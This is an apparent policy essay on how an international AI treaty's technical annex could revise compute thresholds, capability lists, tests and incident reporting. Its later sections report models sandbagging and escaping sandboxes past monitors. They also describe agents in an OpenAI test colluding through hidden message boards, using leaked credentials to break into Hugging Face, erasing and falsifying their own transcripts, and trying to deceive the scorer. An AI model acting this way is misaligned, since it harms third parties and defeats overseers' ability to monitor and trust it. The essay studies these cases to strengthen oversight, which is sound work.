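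A second conflict concerns annexes. Article III has the conference revise them on the council's recommendation, while Article XIV lets the agency's technical secretariat change definitions and methods with a majority vote of the council. The thresholds are currently in the articles, where the secretariat and council can change them, but the drafters expect that a real treaty would probably leave such details out of its main text. Moving the thresholds to an annex could make them harder to change, because a change might then need a vote of the conference, which may meet only once a year.

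The November draft avoids these problems because only the Council can amend it, by consensus. This is quick, but it lets the United States and China rewrite the agreement for every other party. The others may suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote and no opt-out. A state that disliked an amendment could leave after 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

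### Government institutes that could halt training

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional AI safety treaty" that gives experts more direct power. Governments' AI safety institutes would set and revise a compute threshold and decide how to calculate it. Above the threshold, the institutes would test models during training, and accredited private auditors could check developers' security and management. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the treaty's parties would have to ensure that its development paused.

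The institutes would therefore decide the threshold. For a pause, they would make a finding that obliges governments to act. The proposal does not give a number for the threshold or provide for a vote, veto or appeal.

It also leaves open what happens when institutes disagree. Scholefield and colleagues expect that an institute may be able to examine the inner workings of only its own country's models, so they want institutes to recognise one another's results. China would then have to accept an American institute's verdict on an American model, and vice versa. Recognition would be harder to arrange because China had no official national institute when they wrote, although other researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that performed similar functions. The institutes are also public bodies, which a government can reorganise if it dislikes their findings.

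The standard of proof needs more work. In one sentence, the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but in the next, a pause follows if they determine that it does. Many models will meet neither standard, because testers will find no serious danger but be unable to rule one out. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. An honest institute could therefore approve very few models under the first standard and stop very few under the second.

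### A proposal that leaves decisions with states

In contrast, Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that governments keep the final decision. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to a limit on training compute, and asks when they should raise it. A new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society, and the parties would have to agree to them. If they could not agree within five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

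Finke considered having a council of safety experts approve any relaxation of the rules, but saw a problem with sovereignty. The experts might weigh mass unemployment against rogue AI differently than a government would, or be more or less cautious than the governments collectively. States that foresaw this would be less willing to join.

The drawback of Finke's solution is that extending the limits requires agreement, so delay helps any government that wants them to end. The MIRI draft has unlimited duration, so delay leaves the limit unchanged. Finke suggests that a named group of parties could decide if unanimity seemed too unlikely, which would reduce the problem but exclude some states from the decision.

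Finke would also let a party leave in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice, compared with 12 in the MIRI draft. He bases the figure on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months, so that the parties would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement started to build one. But a shorter notice period also gives the remaining parties less time to react to a withdrawal. A treaty would also need a procedure for lowering the limit in an emergency, which the plan lacks.

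### Other proposed limits and agencies

People who want a compute limit disagree widely about where to set it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would make training illegal above a specified level. Those levels range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference. Experts with power to revise a threshold would therefore have little agreed science to constrain them.

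The proposals also differ on how often to revise the rules. Miotti and Wasil's proposal, which Scholefield and colleagues review, would have states meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise them. Other researchers in the same review want revisions as often as every couple of months, which would be hard to do without delegating the work to a technical body.

Several authors propose a new agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes Robinson's plan for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency convened by the UN. The plan would begin with talks between the United States and China and aims for an initial agency by 2028. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for emergency procedures to suspend risky experiments, halt the deployment of models and freeze financial flows, and cites WHO's emergency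 committee as a precedent. That committee is a poor precedent for such powers because its advice can lead only to non-binding recommendations.

### Objections and replies

A common doubt is whether anyone could enforce these rules. International proposals rely on tools, such as meters built into chips, that "do not yet exist at governance grade", according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Scher and colleagues answer that inspectors could start with physical access, cameras and measurements of power use, and that owners would have to switch off any chips the inspectors could not check. They estimate that secure on-chip monitoring would take another two to five years to develop. Martin and Kelly (2026) likewise argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that authorities can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

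This answer is reasonable for large data centres but weaker for small clusters. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 chips, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Their proposed limit is 16 chips, and an emergency cut to 8 might be lawful but impossible to enforce.

They also concede that governments lacked the political will for such an agreement in 2025, and suggest starting with transparency measures. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They asked for the means to slow down, a much smaller request than a ban.

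The sovereignty objection is especially serious for the MIRI draft because of its enforcement clause. The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds a compute limit without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Any party may then act to stop them, even against a state that never joined, and may use sabotage or military force as a last resort. One official's emergency change could therefore make an ordinary training run possible grounds for an attack. Scher and colleagues reply that states would protect themselves anyway, and that written conditions make abuse less likely. Force would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the Council would review it. But the Council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Drafters should at least ensure that an emergency change cannot justify force until the Council has confirmed the change.

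Scher and colleagues respond to the charge that their plan could help authoritarian governments by arguing that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That answers a worry about companies more than one about two governments with a veto over everyone else's training. They defend the small Council, in the version they presented at a conference in 2026, by arguing that an agreement is most responsive when few parties have to agree to change it. That is true when the two governments agree, but a council of two is also the easiest kind to deadlock if they don't.

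Finally, a halt would mean giving up useful AI. Scher and colleagues accept this, along with the loss of the American lead and costs to industry and financial markets. But they argue that people could keep using existing models and developing AI for particular purposes, and that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable. A reader who accepts that figure may still doubt the remedy. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), the book argues much less fully that a treaty is the best way to avoid catastrophe, or that governments must enact one now.

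How much the world would lose depends partly on the technical body. The website's *Article VIII* restricts any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that makes them more capable or efficient. The November draft restricts only research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification. The narrower wording would allow more research, but it is vaguer, so the experts would find it harder to defend against companies and governments that want it changed. Either government could also veto the experts' exceptions for medicine and other uses, for example because an exception would mainly help the other's companies.

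## A worked technical annex for frontier AI

The MIRI draft gives one technical body similar powers over compute thresholds, training techniques and restricted research. Some of these subjects are more technical and others more political, so an annex could use a different mechanism for each. The illustrative annex below does this for the invented treaty, which requires inspectors for any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP.

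| Entry | What the annex contains | Question for experts | Question for governments | Device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ FLOP, with a counting method | How much compute now produces a model of a given ability? | How capable may a model be before inspectors must attend its training? | Default approval for cuts, a vote for increases |
| Dangerous capabilities | Helping a novice make a pathogen; breaking into well-defended networks without human help; escaping a developer's control | Does a model have the ability? | Which abilities justify international control? | A determinative finding, then an adjustment by vote |
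| Testing protocol | A dated version of a standard for running tests | Which tests detect the ability, and how often are they wrong? | How many safe models is it worth delaying to stop a dangerous one? | An incorporated standard, with new versions by tacit acceptance |
| Serious incident | Four yes-or-no questions | What did the model do, and what did it reach? | How much must go wrong before a government has to tell the others? | A trigger |

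### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose the amount they need falls by a factor of *g* each year, and a treaty leaves its threshold *T* unchanged for *L* years. A training run of *T* FLOP will then produce a model that would have taken *T* × *g*ᴸ FLOP at the start. If *g* is 3, *g*ᴸ is about 1.1 after one month, 1.7 after six months and 9 after two years.

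The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The study covered only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Even at this rate, a model that needed 10,000 advanced chips in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates.

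The best current estimate is probably 10. Anson Ho reached it after reviewing the published estimates for *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter article from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. His figure is more useful for a treaty because it includes the later stages of training, where developers now make many of their gains. But it is very uncertain, as Ho gives an 80 per cent chance that the true value lies between 2 and 50 and says his guess might change depending on the day.

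| Annual gain (*g*) | After one month | After six months | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (low end of Ho's range) | 1.06 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 3 (the 2024 study) | 1.1 | 1.7 | 9 |
| 10 (Ho's best guess) | 1.2 | 3.2 | 100 |
| 50 (high end of Ho's range) | 1.4 | 7.1 | 2,500 |

Under Ho's best guess for *g*, if governments left a limit of 10²⁶ unchanged for two years, it would permit models that had needed 10²⁸ when the limit was set. To keep the same models under inspection, governments would have to cut the limit tenfold every year. If an article of the treaty set a floor of 10²⁴, they would reach it in two years and then need a ratified amendment to go lower. They would reach it after more than six years if *g* were 2, and after about 14 months if *g* were 50.

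The range is so wide partly because there is little data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines the results of many tests into one capability score, *C*, for each model. It assumes that *C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*, where *F* is the training compute, *k* measures how much extra compute helps and *b* measures the quality of the training method. It estimates *k* at 0.168 and finds that *b* rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell each year by a factor of *e* raised to the power 0.297/0.168, or about 6. But the estimate of *k* comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models. Two of them imply that the compute needed fell by factors of 4 and 5 a year, and the third implies a factor of 20. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, at the top of the published range, estimates that the compute needed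 halves every two months.

Researchers also disagree about what these studies measure. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the apparent progress comes from larger training runs, because some newer methods have an advantage that grows with scale. In one comparison that Epoch AI reproduces, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this is right, a treaty that stopped training runs from growing would also lower *g*. Drafters should not count on that, since the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP and the argument extrapolates to 10²³. Automation could also raise *g*. If AI systems doing research doubled the pace of efficiency gains, *g* would be squared, from 10 to 100.

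### How long each device takes

The table compares the devices using one or two precedents for each. The last column gives the factor by which a fixed limit would slip in the time the device takes, assuming *g* = 10.

| Device and precedent | Time to take effect | What blocks the change | How one state escapes | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratified amendment (Kigali) | Just over two years from adoption | Too few ratifications (it needed 20) | It does not ratify | About 160 |
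| Tacit acceptance (aviation) | About four months from adoption | Disapproval by 97 of 193 states | It files a difference | 2.3 |
| Tacit acceptance (chemical weapons) | About a year, if every stage takes its full time | One objection sends it to the conference, where over a third of votes can defeat it | It must withdraw | 10 |
| Adjustment (ozone) | About a year from the proposal | Over a third of votes, or half of either group of states | It must withdraw | 10 |
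| Determinative finding (HHC) | 11 months from expert review | 18 of the Commission's 53 members withholding support | It claims a partial exemption | 8 |
| Default approval (seabed mining) | 60 days from the recommendation | Two thirds of the Council's votes and a majority in every chamber | None inside the treaty | 1.5 |
| Incorporated standard (anti-doping list) | 45 days from notice | Two thirds of parties | It opts out | 1.3 |
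| Trigger (EU scientific panel) | Two weeks from a complete alert | 30 of the panel's 60 members withholding support | The AI Office may close the alert | 1.1 |

These times start at different points, so the comparison is rough. They also leave out most of the experts' preparation. Over a three-year work cycle like that of ICAO's environmental committee, a fixed limit would fall out of date by a factor of 1,000 before any vote.

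Faster devices usually provide less control. Those that act within 60 days either let a minority of governments prevail or, like the EU's trigger, compel very little. Adjustment is an exception, because most of its delay comes from two six-month waiting periods that drafters could shorten. If an AI treaty required 60 days' notice of a proposal and brought the change into force 30 days after the vote, the limit would slip by a factor of about 1.8 instead of 10, and governments would still have to approve the change.

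### Setting the compute threshold

Regulators use training compute as a proxy for danger because they can estimate it from chips and electricity before a model exists, when its abilities can't yet be tested. But the proxy is crude. OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than it used for the older and less capable GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

*Beyond Training* (2026) describes four ways a developer can build a model with frontier abilities while staying below a threshold. The developer can fine-tune a smaller model (train it further for particular tasks), reuse parts of existing models, expand an existing model, or let a model compute for longer when it answers. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. None of the legal thresholds that *Beyond Training* compares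 creates any duty for the compute companies use to run models.

Some proposals therefore limit the speed of computing clusters as well as the size of training runs. Two drafts in *How to Catch a GPU* would prohibit clusters faster than 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ operations a second. At the higher limit, a cluster would need about 12 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, which would give inspectors some time to notice an undeclared run. A speed limit would also restrict how many copies of a model could run on one cluster.

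Default approval is the best way to lower the threshold, because lowering it is routine maintenance that governments would often do late. Every six months, experts would recommend a new figure, which would apply after 30 days unless two thirds of the council rejected it. No single cut could exceed a factor of five, and the threshold could not fall below 10²⁴. Raising the threshold would require two thirds of the council to vote in favor.

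Opponents could reasonably say that the experts have no technical answer. With *g* anywhere between 2 and 50, six months of progress would justify dividing the limit by any number from 1.4 to 7, and choosing that number is a political decision. Drafters could narrow the experts' discretion by tying each recommendation to models that exist. The experts would identify the smallest training run that had produced a model with a listed dangerous capability, and set the threshold at a fraction of its compute that governments had agreed in advance. Other governments could check that figure. But the threshold would always come somewhat late, because somebody would have to train a dangerous model before the experts could find it.

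If *g* stays high for several years, a worse problem arises that no procedure for changing the number would fix. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that dangerous training would eventually fit on clusters too small for anyone to monitor, and that compute limits would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card were enough.

### Adding a dangerous capability

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework with capability thresholds that call for stronger safeguards, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). In August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached the company's critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused some internal work on the model until security improved, Fortune (2026) reported. The company had written the threshold and chose the response itself.

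A list in a treaty would give these choices to governments. Experts can test whether a model can break into a well-defended network. Whether that ability should count as dangerous is a political question, because companies use it to find weaknesses in their own systems and armed forces want to do the same.

The annex therefore divides the work as the 1971 drug convention does. Experts would determine whether models had an ability, and the council would have to accept their finding. The council could then add the ability to the list by a two-thirds vote, and the addition would bind every party after 30 days. Governments should have to vote for each addition and defend their vote at home, rather than let it pass by default, because it would restrain developers in a way that no parliament considered when it ratified the treaty.

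Voting takes time, and dangerous abilities spread quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Within about half a year, an ability that appears in a closed model may also be in a model that anyone can download. To cover the time a vote takes, two thirds of the experts could list an ability provisionally for 90 days. Developers would have to test for it during that period but could continue training.

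A government with powerful cyber forces might still refuse to join a treaty that let other states vote to restrict such models. An opt-out would keep that government in the treaty but exempt some of the models that matter most. It would be better to settle cyberattacks and other contentious items in the original negotiations, and use the voting procedure for dangers nobody has thought of yet. This would make the original negotiations harder, but governments could then join more easily.

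### Choosing the tests

Whether a model passes a test depends on how many attempts the testers make, what tools they give it, whether they switch off its safeguards and what the pass mark is. Suppose 5 of 100 models are dangerous. A strict mark might stop all 5 but also 20 safe models, while a lenient one might stop 3 dangerous models and only 2 safe ones. Experts can measure these error rates, but governments have to choose which to accept.

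The annex would incorporate a dated standard written by national testing institutes. A new version would replace it after 60 days unless a third of the parties objected. This procedure, called tacit acceptance, suits a testing method because most changes would be urgent for testers but of little interest to foreign ministries. The pass marks would stay in the annex itself, and only a vote could change them. States could not opt out, because developers might then move to whichever country had the easiest tests.

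Publishing a protocol lets developers train their models to pass it. The institutes could keep some questions secret and replace them regularly, but governments would then have to accept tests they had not seen. A more basic problem is that a protocol that takes effect in 60 days is of little use to an institute that cannot afford to run it. Rapid development and soaring compute costs were already straining the researchers who evaluate frontier models in July 2026, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

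### Whether tests can support binding findings

Testers commonly have one AI system monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes as it works. On 2 December 2026, AISI published evidence that this method is becoming less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

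*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model. Monitoring a model's written reasoning reveals less when the model can do more of the work without writing.

In another experiment, AISI told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. The monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alert in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. However, Mythos refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16 per cent of all its runs. AISI was also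 testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

Models also detect when someone is testing them. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, or hide an ability by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS, notes that researchers have learned much of what they know about sandbagging by reading models' written reasoning. Testers are therefore losing some of their best evidence of whether a poor score is genuine.

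The trend may well continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models reason better without writing, and that some later training gives models more control over what they write. It concluded that models will become harder to monitor in this way as they become more intelligent. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that takes long reasoning or is hard to hide, but its *Technical primer* (2026) describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood".

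These problems weaken negative results much more than positive ones. If a model breaks into a realistic test network, it has the ability to do so, whatever it wrote along the way. If it fails, it may lack the ability, it may be sandbagging, or the testers may have given it the wrong tools. Tests can therefore support a binding finding that a model has a dangerous capability, but not yet a finding that it lacks one.

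The annex should treat positive and negative findings differently. A positive finding would bind the council once a second institute had reproduced it. A negative finding would record only that testers had not found the ability. It would expire after six months, or earlier if the developer trained the model further, and no state could present it as a certificate of safety.

Developers would complain that under this rule a test can restrict a model but never clear it. Positive results can also be wrong. During a cyber evaluation that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, AISI found that a model had written and run code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation system. If such an attempt succeeded, a careless scorer could record it as skill at the intended task. Requiring a second institute to repeat the test would catch many such errors, and the developer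 should be able to inspect the method before the council votes. The rule would still favour restriction, and governments would have to decide whether to accept that.

### Defining a serious incident

The fourth entry follows the health regulations' reporting chart. A developer would answer four questions about any event involving a frontier model:

- Did the model act outside the limits that its developer or tester had set?
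- Did it reach computers or data belonging to someone else?
- Did it hide its actions or falsify records of them?
- Could the harm spread to another country?

If at least two answers were yes, the developer would have 24 hours to tell its government, which would have another 24 hours to tell the treaty's secretariat. The duty would cover unreleased models and would also apply to government testers, who can lose control of a model too. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most evaluation work by October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

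The facts are a technical matter, and governments have to decide how low to set the threshold. A trigger suits this entry because a report is useful only if it arrives quickly, and because a developer would at first only have to preserve its records and answer questions. Suspending a model would need a separate council vote.

The main risk of a low bar is that the secretariat would receive too many reports. Testers deliberately provoke misbehaviour, as AISI did when it told models to escape, and those runs would produce yes answers every day. The entry should therefore exclude actions that testers requested and kept inside a closed environment. Companies would also worry about revealing security weaknesses to rivals, so a first report could consist of the four answers and a contact name, with the details sent later through a secure channel.

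### The Hugging Face break-in under the annex

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of this entry. Most of what outsiders know about the agents' behaviour comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR wrote with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group.

OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a string called a flag. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to isolate from one another. Some of their tasks were impossible because of faults in the test. Agents looking for a way to cheat noticed one another's activity in Artifactory, a repository from which they could install software, and began leaving messages there. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

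The agents soon worked out how to generate the flags. But they wrongly believed that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained the flags, so they started looking for ways to deceive it. Some thought that records held by Hugging Face might reveal how the scoring worked, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the annex would have required |
|---|---|---|
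| 26 June | A model gained administrator access to Artifactory, inside OpenAI | Nothing, with only one clear yes |
| 8 July | Agents set up the main message board | Nothing, with only one clear yes |
| 10 July | An agent found working Hugging Face credentials online and shared them | A report, if anyone had used them to reach private data |
| 11 July | Agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers | A report within 24 hours of OpenAI learning of it |
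| 13 July | Hugging Face cut the agents off | Preservation of all records, once OpenAI had reported |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | Questions from the secretariat, if OpenAI had not reported |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | Nothing new |

The first two rows show a weakness in the chart. A model had exceeded its limits more than two weeks before the attack, but everything it reached belonged to OpenAI. According to METR, OpenAI has also said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. Drafters could require developers to log events with one yes answer and send the log to the secretariat every month. With such a log, experts might have seen the pattern before agents attacked another company.

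**Who reports.** Under the annex, OpenAI would report to the US government, which would notify the secretariat. Existing law did not clearly require OpenAI to tell anyone about the hack. California's frontier AI law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but a state official told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The law mainly targets catastrophic risks, which a California Assembly analysis describes as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI has since asked the state to toughen the law, as TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported.

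The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives signatories, including OpenAI, five days to report a cybersecurity breach. But the AI Act's duty to report begins when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal one it never released (TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). The annex covers unreleased models and requires no minimum level of damage, so it would have closed both gaps.

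**Who classifies.** The treaty's expert body would have three days to confirm the answers. It would need to establish only that the agents had exceeded their limits and had reached Hugging Face's servers. Explaining the agents' behaviour first would have taken far too long. METR's team planned to spend two days at OpenAI but returned twice for more data, and substantially revised its account each time. It spent six days on site in all and used about $400,000 in computing credits.

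Under the annex, OpenAI would then have to preserve its records at once, because resetting an agent's working environment erased recent activity from its transcript, and some agents tried to cause resets for that reason. Investigators would then need guaranteed access. METR had over a thousand unredacted transcripts but could not query the main model involved. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, and the seven questions it agreed with METR left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach and whether the agents had used the message board to attack anyone else. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. METR wants future investigators to be able to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause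 investigations*.

Even with a report and an investigation, some matters, such as motive, would remain in dispute. Mission Local described the attack as essentially an attempt to steal the answers to the test. METR found that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scoring system, because many already believed that their tasks had no legitimate solution. For a government deciding how to respond, hundreds of agents cooperating to deceive their evaluators are more worrying than a model that steals answers.

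Accounts of the damage also differ. In July, KQED reported that it was still unclear whether the attackers had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, states that they stole no customer data. Whether they took data would not affect the annex's classification, but it might affect compensation and any decision to suspend the model.

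The most serious doubt is whether the transcripts are reliable, because agents developed a way to make them record one command while the agents ran another. METR found clear signs of this in 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7 per cent). The cases it saw were small tests, but it could not rule out that it had missed more sophisticated ones. It had also delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that it considered often unreliable, because people could not read so much material in the time. An expert body deciding whether a model had falsified records would therefore rely partly on records that the model could have falsified. To address this, the testing protocol should require developers to keep a second log on a system that the agents under test cannot reach.
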